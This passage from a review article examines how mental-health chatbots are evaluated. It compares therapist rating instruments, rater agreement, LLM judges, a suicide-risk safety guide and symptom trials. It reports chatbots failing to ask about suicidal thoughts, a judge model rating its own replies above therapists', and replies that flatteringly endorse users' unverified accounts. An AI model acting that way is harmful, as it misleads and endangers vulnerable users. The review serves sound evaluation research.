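| Coherence | Yes | No | No | No | Partly (responsiveness) | No |
| Informativeness | Yes | Counted, but earns no credit | No | No | No | No |
| Fluency | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Collaboration | No | Yes (partnership) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
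| Guided discovery | No | Partly (drawing out reasons for change) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Restraint in giving advice | No | Yes | Partly (guided discovery) | No | No | No |
| Agreement on goals | No | Partly (seeking collaboration) | Partly (agenda) | Yes | No | No |
| Response to risk | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Only empathy appears in every column, and its definitions conflict. Moyers and colleagues warn MITI coders not to confuse empathy with sympathy, warmth or support. An empathy score of 4 requires accurate understanding of what the client has said, and a 5 requires understanding of what the client means but hasn't said. The reply "Oh no, I'm so sorry! That's heartbreaking, and I feel awful for you" would earn nothing for empathy under the MITI, but it would score for concern and warmth on the Therapist Empathy Scale. Neither clinical researchers nor chatbot researchers have settled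 whether empathy includes warmth.

No therapist instrument rates fluency, presumably because nobody doubts that a trained therapist can form a sentence.

The last row shows the most serious gap. A chatbot that misses a hint of suicide can still score well on all four criteria, and the therapist instruments have no item for this either. Those instruments measure how well therapists deliver a treatment, while professional training and supervision cover suicide risk. A chatbot has no supervisor reading along, so anyone testing one has to add safety as a separate criterion.

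### When advice lowers the score

A reply full of useful suggestions scores high for informativeness as Qian and colleagues define it, but it can count against the clinician in motivational interviewing.

MITI coders mark "persuade" when a clinician gives advice, tips or solutions without making clear that the client is free to ignore them. The manual classes only persuading and confronting as contrary to motivational interviewing, which holds that people are more likely to act on reasons they have voiced themselves. The manual also lists supplying expertise as a sign of poor partnership when clinician and client could have solved the problem together.

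Suppose a chatbot tells the person who missed the promotion, "Ask your manager for written feedback, ring a colleague tonight, and keep your phone out of the bedroom." A rater might well give this advice a 5 for informativeness, while a MITI coder would mark it as persuasion.

The same advice would be coded differently if the user had asked what to do, or if the chatbot had first asked whether suggestions would help. The coder would then mark "persuade with permission", which doesn't count against the clinician. Neutral facts, such as "Many people sleep badly after a setback at work", are also acceptable. They are coded as "giving information", and coders who can't decide between information and persuasion must choose information. The conflict is therefore over unrequested advice, which would probably get the same informativeness rating if the user had asked for it.

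Coders mark each behaviour at most once per turn, which suits spoken conversation better than chatbot replies. A reply with ten unrequested tips adds one to the persuasion count, the same as a reply with one tip.

The MITI's rule on advice is also specific to motivational interviewing. Moyers and colleagues write that the instrument is of limited value unless the conversation is about changing a specific behaviour, and the person who missed the promotion hasn't named one. The CTRS, by contrast, gives credit for homework and for applying CBT techniques. Someone who wants practical help may also find it infuriating when a chatbot holds back advice. A reply with a low MITI score is poor motivational interviewing, but its advice may still be good.

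### How closely trained raters agree

MITI coders don't have to be therapists, but they do need a lot of training. Moyers, Rowell and colleagues (2016) tested the current version with four trained undergraduates, who coded 50 recordings of real sessions. According to *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing*, the manual for an earlier version put initial training at more than 40 hours, probably followed by weekly group practice.

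Even then, global scores can be unreliable. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* reports a trial of a programme that relied on motivational interviewing. The researchers dropped all five global ratings from their version of the instrument because raters agreed too little, but kept the behaviour counts. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed best on things they could point to in the text.

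Researchers have studied the CTRS more than the other instruments, and the results vary widely. In *Reliability of a measure of the quality of cognitive therapy*, Dobson, Shaw and Vallis (1985) had four experienced cognitive therapists rate 21 videotaped sessions and found significant positive correlations between their ratings. Vallis and colleagues put reliability at 0.59 in 1986. Papers still quote that figure, but it seems to rest on only ten sessions, the number listed in *The quality of research exploring in-session measures of CBT competence* (Rayson, Waddington and Hare, 2022).

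*Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools* (Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson, 2019) provides a more realistic figure. Six clinical psychologists, all tutors on the same CBT course, independently scored 25 recordings of trainees with the revised scale. They had used the scale for years and attended annual meetings to keep their scoring consistent. The ICC for the total score was 0.42 for a single rater (confidence interval 0.26 to 0.62). Removing one tutor who agreed poorly with the others raised it to 0.52.

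The tutors had to explain their scores, so Roth and colleagues could see where they disagreed. When a therapist did something well early in the session and badly later, some tutors averaged the two and others scored the best or worst moment. When a therapist set up a technique skilfully but applied it to a side issue, some tutors gave a high score for the skill and others gave a low one for missing the main issue. A longer list of anchors wouldn't necessarily prevent either disagreement.

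Roth and colleagues also cite a review of 20 studies in which ICCs for the scale and its variants ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, with a median of 0.65. The high values seem to come from raters who work together, since a team can learn to score alike without scoring as other experts would. In one depression trial, raters who had worked together reached 0.94, but the figure fell to 0.47 when the researchers included an outside expert. In another comparison, two independent experts and an in-house rater had ICCs between 0.01 and 0.08, which is practically no agreement.

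Rayson and colleagues reviewed ten studies of CBT scales and judged most of the evidence "poor" to "fair", mainly because of small samples. Total scores were often reliable even when individual items weren't. They recommend two assessors for each session. Among Roth and colleagues' tutors, the reliability of a single rater was 0.42. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that two raters would raise this to 0.60 and about four would raise it to 0.75.

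These figures are no better than many of those for rating chatbot replies. The ICC for empathy was 0.78 between the psychotherapists in Napiwotzki and colleagues' study and 0.20 among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, and 0.42 falls between them. The therapist instruments are worth borrowing from because their questions are better.

### Scoring chatbots with therapist instruments

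The most ambitious attempt is *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir et al., 2026), which uses the CTRS first to score chatbots and then to train them. Seven LLMs played the therapist in 116 conversations with a simulated patient. Each conversation had only ten messages, five from each side, which Huang and colleagues consider roughly equal to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. Two licensed CBT practitioners scored the conversations on the 11 CTRS items and marked whether the chatbot had made any of four safety errors: giving medical opinions or recommending medication, failing to address a crisis, failing to address abuse, and failing to address trouble functioning in daily life.

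The practitioners' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was highest for pacing (0.72), homework (0.70) and feedback (0.66). Huang and colleagues dropped the two items with the lowest agreement, guided discovery (0.23) and CBT techniques (0.35), before using the scores for training. They describe agreement on the remaining nine as at least moderate, although alpha for interpersonal effectiveness was 0.37.

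Dropping guided discovery may have been a mistake. The two practitioners' rankings of the conversations correlated at 0.54 on that item, higher than on understanding (0.43) or interpersonal effectiveness (0.42), both of which were kept. They probably had a similar idea of which conversations were better but differed in how strictly they scored them. More practice scoring together might have fixed that. Without the item, training gave the chatbot no direct reward for letting patients work things out for themselves.

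An LLM judge given the full scoring guide and examples then scored the same conversations. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores. Huang and colleagues compare this with the 0.59 from 1986, but the two numbers measure different things, and the older one comes from those ten sessions. The judge detected 90% of the safety errors that were common enough to test, but its F1 was only 0.55, so it must also have raised many false alarms.

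Huang and colleagues used this judge's scores to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its average score from human raters rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 0.9 to 3.4 on the CTRS's own scale, where 3 is satisfactory). This rise in human ratings is good evidence that the training did more than raise the judge's scores. The rate of safety errors fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

The formula for the training reward shows how easily safety gets lost in a composite score:

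reward = sum of the nine CTRS scores, each divided by 6 − 0.1 × number of safety errors

Gaining one point on any single item adds 1/6, or about 0.17, while ignoring a crisis subtracts 0.1. A chatbot that set slightly better homework but failed to respond to a suicidal patient would score higher than one that responded but set slightly worse homework. Huang and colleagues report testing other settings before choosing this penalty, and the errors did become rarer. Even so, capping the score whenever a chatbot ignores a crisis would stop better homework from making up for it.

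Researchers have so far mostly used the Working Alliance Inventory to test LLMs as raters of human counsellors. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study by Li and colleagues of 859 text counselling sessions between nine counsellors and 82 clients. Four LLMs scored each session from 1 to 5 on the inventory's observer form. Guidelines detailing the behaviour behind each score raised the LLMs' average correlation with human raters by about 24%. For a subtle item on whether counsellor and client liked each other, GPT-4's correlation rose by 76%. GPT-4 with detailed guidelines and step-by-step reasoning did best, with a correlation of about 0.50, which means its scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings.

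Kampman, Phang and colleagues (2024) adapted the Therapist Empathy Scale for *A Multi-Agent Dual Dialogue System to Support Mental Health Care Providers*. They dropped two of the nine items, expressiveness and responsiveness, because they were largely irrelevant to written replies. Ten people with some mental health training then scored 25 replies from professional therapists and 25 from each of three LLMs, all to posts on a Singaporean support forum.

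| Source of reply | Average from human raters | Average from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 4.40 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.98 | 5.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.11 | 4.97 |

The human raters ranked GPT-4o's replies last, while GPT-4o ranked the therapists' replies last. Even with a clinical scale, the LLM judge disagreed with people and scored its own replies a full point higher than they did. A few raters said the AI replies were easy to spot. Kampman and colleagues think GPT-4o's bullet points gave it away, which may have lowered its scores. Only one person rated each reply, so the study can't show whether the adapted scale is reliable.

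All these adaptations use the instruments in conditions somewhat different from those they were made for. MITI coders use tone of voice, which a transcript doesn't record, to tell a confrontation from a reflection. CTRS raters expect an agenda and homework, which would be odd in a reply to a single message. Moyers and colleagues themselves point out that a conversation can score low on encouraging change and still be empathic and clinically appropriate.

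### A guide built for suicide risk

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) starts from the gap in the last row of the comparison table. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, restrict it to one question, whether a chatbot responds safely to a user who may be suicidal. They don't try to measure whether the chatbot helps. An LLM plays the user, and an LLM judge rates the conversation on five dimensions:

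- detecting possible risk
- confirming it by asking
- guiding the person to human help
- being supportive
- keeping within the limits of an AI

Each dimension gets one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The judge chooses the rating by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. Each question covers one specific failure, such as never asking directly about suicidal thoughts, and the most serious failures come first. A yes settles the rating for that dimension. The chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge answers all the questions without finding a failure, so good conduct elsewhere can't make up for a dangerous omission.

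Belli and colleagues originally gave the judge the whole guide at once and couldn't tell why it had chosen a rating. They report that the series of questions made both clinicians and LLMs more consistent.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the guide in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha for their overall agreement was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). When GPT-4o acted as a judge, its agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81. Adding it as another rater gave an overall agreement of 0.76, so it agreed with individual clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

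The results show that the four criteria would miss a chatbot's failure to ask questions a clinician would consider essential. On confirming risk, 144 of the clinicians' 270 ratings (53%) were "high potential for harm" because the chatbot never clarified whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Clinicians gave that rating only four times out of 270 on detection, for overlooking signs of risk, and twice out of 270 on supportive conversation, the dimension closest to empathy.

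Even with concrete questions, clinicians disagreed in about a quarter of comparisons, most often with one choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". The design probably contributes to this, since noticing or overlooking one serious failure moves a rating from one end of the scale to the other. The LLM judges also missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians rated as high potential for harm, which is a lot for a safety test.

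The 0.77 may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that built the guide. They trained together, and the researchers checked their agreement and gave feedback after every 30 conversations. Roth and colleagues' evidence suggests that outside clinicians would agree with them less.

The simulated users are another weakness. Bentley and colleagues instructed them to disclose suicidal thoughts with varying degrees of openness, but the clinicians' ratings of their openness matched the instructions only 37% of the time. The guide therefore still needs a proper test with users who only hint at suicidal thoughts, because their risk is hardest to detect.

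## Comparison with what clients report and how they fare

Nearly all the scores described so far come from observers who weren't seeking help themselves. A high score would mean more if it correlated with something that matters to the person seeking help. Researchers can compare the scores with users' own ratings, what clients do next in a session, and changes in symptoms.

### How users and professionals rate the same answers

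*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer strangers. The researchers recruited 150 adults in the United States and 23 licensed therapists. Each person rated a therapist's answer and an LLM's answer to three of the questions, and the researchers didn't mention LLMs until the rating was over. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an answer was clear, supportive and respectful, that it answered the question, and that they liked it overall. The therapists also judged whether each answer was professionally acceptable.

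The lay raters scored ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama above the human therapists on every statement, by margins that would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries. The therapist raters also favored the LLMs in all 18 of their comparisons (six statements for each of three LLMs), but with only 23 raters, this evidence is much weaker. Only three of the 18 results pass the strict threshold that Wang, Keedy and colleagues mention, p < 0.001. Eight pass the usual correction for 18 tests (0.05 / 18, or about 0.0028).

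The two groups of raters broadly agreed, but neither group had asked the questions being answered. The therapists' answers were forum posts, which may be worse than what the same therapists would say to a client, and the LLMs' answers were much longer, which tends to raise ratings. All four groups of lay raters with some experience of therapy favored ChatGPT by less than those with none. The difference was clear only for raters with less than a year of therapy, so this is only a hint that clients judge differently.

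Afterwards, 76% of the lay raters said they would prefer a human therapist if they needed help. Only one of the 23 therapists was even somewhat likely to recommend an LLM for the kind of advice given in therapy sessions, and 70% were extremely unlikely to. These replies don't contradict the ratings, because a person can like an LLM's answer and still want a human therapist. Wang, Keedy and colleagues add that an answer people rate poorly may still do more good.

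Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, compared psychiatrists' and laypeople's ratings only on empathy. Eight chatbots answered 48 common mental health questions. Two psychiatrists, and separately two volunteers with no medical background, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it would make a user feel understood, respected, supported and not judged. Each pair settled its disagreements with a third person. The table gives the share of answers that scored 4 or 5.

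| Chatbot | Psychiatrists | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Think | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Think | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| *All 384 answers* | *28.4%* | *12.0%* |

The two psychiatrists and the two volunteers both put Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 at the top, and their scores have a rank correlation of about 0.74. But the psychiatrists gave high scores more than twice as often as the volunteers. In Kumar and colleagues' study, by contrast, crowdworkers were more lenient than experts, so no fixed correction converts an expert's score into a user's. The gap here could mean only that both volunteers were strict, and they also had to imagine being users.

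Many claims that LLMs are more empathic than people rest on ratings by third parties. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), about 190 crowdworkers rated replies to 15 Reddit posts and found the LLMs' replies more empathic than those of a research assistant with training in psychology. The people who wrote the posts did not rate the replies.

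When researchers ask the people seeking support, their ratings agree only weakly with those of other raters. Kumar and colleagues found weak agreement between support-seekers and experts, and *EmoHarbor* found the same between users and LLM judges who saw only the conversation. Neither study measured whether the people seeking support were right about what helped them.

### Replies that take the user's side

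Users' own ratings may also miss things that matter clinically. Chi and colleagues looked for an example of this by dividing emotional support into three behaviours:

- **Soothe** means treating the person's feelings as understandable, calming them, or affirming their worth.
- **Reframe** means offering another interpretation, explaining why people react this way, or gently questioning the person's moral view of events.
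- **Endorse** means agreeing with the person's account of why something happened, agreeing with their judgement of other people, or intensifying the emotion.

A chatbot might tell the person who missed the promotion, "That's so unfair. Your manager has clearly never respected you." This reply endorses an explanation the chatbot can't check. The reply "Being passed over again really hurts. Do you know what they based the decision on?" is also soothing but leaves the explanation open. A rater could give both replies a 4 for empathy, and the other three criteria wouldn't distinguish them either.

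GPT-5.6 replied to 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from people venting and half from people asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored 8,930 of the replies. Compared with the replies given no special instruction, those in both roles scored higher on Soothe. The friend's replies also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on Endorse and 0.08 lower on Reframe, while the therapist's scored 0.10 lower on Endorse and 0.22 higher on Reframe.

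Chi and colleagues then showed each of 94 American adults one of 30 posts with its three replies. These raters found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for no instruction on a scale from 0 to 4. A majority of the lay raters spotted an Endorse behaviour in only 18 of the 30 cases (60%) where both clinically trained raters had marked one.

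Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot in evaluations based on users' preferences. The helpfulness ratings support them, although the friend's and therapist's replies differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations on Endorse, so a large gap in helpfulness was unlikely. The 60% is weaker evidence, because its confidence interval runs from 42% to 75% and the lay raters did little better on Reframe, at 67%. The lay raters' average also agreed with the trained raters' average (a weighted kappa of 0.41) about as well as the two trained raters agreed with each other, so endorsement seems hard to judge with or without clinical training.

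We also don't know that endorsement does harm. Someone whose manager treated them unfairly may need to hear that, and Chi and colleagues didn't follow anyone to see how they felt later. The lay raters were also judging replies to strangers' posts, and the people who wrote those posts might notice endorsement more easily or like it more.

### What clients do next in a session

Clients' behaviour in a session can be measured without asking anyone for an opinion. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 1,573 sessions between human therapists and 37 clients. GPT-4o-mini scored each therapist turn for empathy, using two EPITOME mechanisms (emotional reaction and understanding) plus reflection, and separately for exploration. It also scored how personal the client's next turn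 was. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the emotions the client expressed.

The table shows how the client's next turn varied with the therapist's behaviour. A coefficient of 0.1 means that when a therapist's turn scored one standard deviation higher, the client's next turn scored a tenth of a standard deviation higher.

| Client's next turn | Therapist's empathy | Therapist's exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | 0.086 | 0.086 |
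| Sadness, anxiety, fear and depression | 0.118 | 0.078 |
| Anger, contempt and disgust | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Surprise | 0.010 | −0.013 |
| Enjoyment | −0.037 | −0.041 |

With 119,233 client turns, even the smallest of these associations is statistically significant, but all are small. Empathy accounts for roughly 0.7% of the variation in self-disclosure. Rapport in the previous session, which GPT-4o-mini scored with the bond items of the Working Alliance Inventory, had almost no association with self-disclosure (−0.003).

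The coefficients don't show that empathy makes clients open up, because nobody assigned therapists to be more or less empathic. A client who starts talking about a bereavement will probably get an empathic reply and keep talking about it, but might have kept talking whatever the therapist said. The statistical model adjusts for the number of earlier sessions and rapport in the previous one, but not for what the client had just said.

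The same LLM scored both the therapist's empathy and the client's self-disclosure. If it tended to score both higher when the topic was emotional, that would create a link between them. This can't explain everything, because the links with sadness and anxiety are about as strong, and a different LLM scored those. The LLMs' scores agreed fairly well with those of trained psychology students (an ICC of 0.60 to 0.75 for the parts of empathy), but Chen and colleagues haven't checked them against clinicians' judgements or clients' outcomes.

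After an empathic turn, clients expressed slightly more sadness and anxiety and slightly less enjoyment. Chen and colleagues think clients may feel safer admitting to distress. Some chatbot studies give credit for moving a user from negative to positive emotions, as in the supportiveness rating described at the start. By that measure, a reply that let someone talk about their grief for the first time could score lower than one that cheered them up. But clients who express sadness aren't necessarily recovering from it, and these transcripts have no symptom scores to show which clients got better.

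### Empathy, alliance and outcome in human therapy

The best evidence linking empathy to recovery comes from research on human therapists. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples totaling 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and outcome (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). The 2011 version, with 59 samples, found 0.31.

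A correlation of 0.28 is moderate. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients who receive above-average empathy from their therapist will have a better-than-average outcome, compared with 41% of other clients. The results also varied considerably between samples.

The working alliance between client and therapist has almost the same link with outcome in face-to-face and internet therapy. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) covered 295 studies and more than 30,000 patients, and found correlations of 0.278 for face-to-face therapy and 0.275 for internet therapy, though only 23 studies examined internet therapy. Alliance measured early in treatment predicts about 5% of the variation in outcomes, according to *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022).

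These two results are less independent than they look. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy*, another meta-analysis, notes that the three qualities overlap heavily when the same person rates them. This could be a halo effect. Causation could also run the other way, with clients thinking well of their therapist because they already feel better.

Elliott and colleagues found that perceptions of empathy, whether from clients, observers or the therapists themselves, predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately therapists read their clients. This supports the four-criterion rubric's use of raters' impressions of empathy, at least for human therapists.

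*Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, 2023) reviewed research on reflecting back what the client has said. It found that reflections are not inherently effective and that their value depends on timing, delivery and adjustment to the client. An LLM can easily put a reflection in every reply, and a rater working from a scoring guide will often reward it. The rater can see the technique in a single reply, but its timing is much harder to judge without the rest of the conversation.

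These findings all concern human therapists, usually over several sessions, and the alliance studies end in 2017, before LLM chatbots existed. Clients gave many of the ratings, whereas the four-criterion rubric normally relies on strangers reading a transcript. None of these meta-analyses covers coherence, informativeness or fluency.

### Symptom changes in chatbot trials

Several studies have measured whether people's symptoms improve when they use an LLM chatbot. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) compared Therabot with a waiting list. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed users of Ash without a comparison group. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues,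 2026) compared a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy with ordinary ChatGPT. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues) tested a chatbot called Kai with students in Israel.

| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a possible eating disorder | Waiting list | Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression |
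| Hull and colleagues | 305 adults with at least moderate symptoms | None | Average depression score (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) fell from 15.5 to 10.8 in six weeks |
| Kuta and colleagues | 185 adults | ChatGPT, or questionnaires only | Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires only, with no significant difference between the two |
| Shoshani and colleagues | 977 students | Group therapy, or waiting list | Anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) improved by about 2.1 points more than with either alternative |

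The effects on symptoms are promising but uneven. In the student trial, more than half of the advantage over the waiting list on anxiety came from the waiting students getting worse. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found a modest effect on depression (d = −0.40, ten studies) and none on anxiety (d = −0.03, eight studies).

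None of the four studies in the table appears to have scored the chatbot's replies for empathy, coherence, informativeness or fluency. Hull and colleagues say one of their limitations is that they did not analyze what was said. The link between these four ratings and symptom change is therefore untested for chatbots.

The trials collected users' own opinions. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Therabot's users reported trusting it about as much as a mental health professional. ReachMD, a medical news outlet, describes a trial with 995 students that measured their alliance with a chatbot. Its design is so close to that of Shoshani and colleagues' trial that the two trials may share participants.

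Hull and colleagues come closest to testing a link. Users of Ash rated their alliance with it after two weeks, and higher ratings predicted greater improvement in depression by week six. The ratings explained 9% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.30, which is very close to the figure for human therapists. Users who rated the alliance ten points higher (on a scale from 12 to 60) seem to have ended up about 1.6 points better on the PHQ-9.

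But early relief could have produced the high ratings. The users who improved fastest gave the highest alliance ratings, and by week two, when they gave those ratings, their average depression score had already dropped below the clinical threshold. The sample also excludes anyone who never completed a follow-up, so people who disliked Ash and left at once aren't in it. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. These are also users' ratings of a relationship, so they are weak evidence of what a crowdworker's score for one reply would predict.

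Kuta and colleagues' result raises a different possibility, that the quality of individual replies matters less than having something to talk to. Their trial did not detect an advantage for a chatbot built for therapy over ChatGPT. But with about 60 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the whole effect of CBT chatbots on depression in the meta-analysis.

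Researchers could test the link with data of the kind they already collect. Suppose perfectly reliable empathy scores would correlate with symptom change at 0.28, as in human therapy. Unreliable scores shrink a correlation by the square root of their reliability:

| Who scores the transcripts | Reliability | Expected correlation | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfectly reliable rater | 1.00 | 0.28 | about 100 |
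| Mean of three psychiatrists | 0.44 | 0.19 | about 225 |
| One psychiatrist | 0.20 | 0.13 | about 500 |

The reliabilities of 0.44 and 0.20 are those of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. The last column gives the number of users needed for an 80% chance of detecting the link. Hull and colleagues' 305 users, or the 329 students who used Kai, would be enough if three people scored each transcript. The number needed could be higher, because one chatbot's replies to different users probably vary less in empathy than the work of different therapists does.

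A correlation between reply quality and improvement would not show whether better replies help clients or easier clients bring out better replies. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that differ in little except the quality of their replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial roughly like this, in which 160 adults used either a rules-based version of the Woebot chatbot or the same programme with generative AI added. The trial lasted two weeks and focused on safety and user experience, so a test of symptom change would need to run longer and also score the transcripts.
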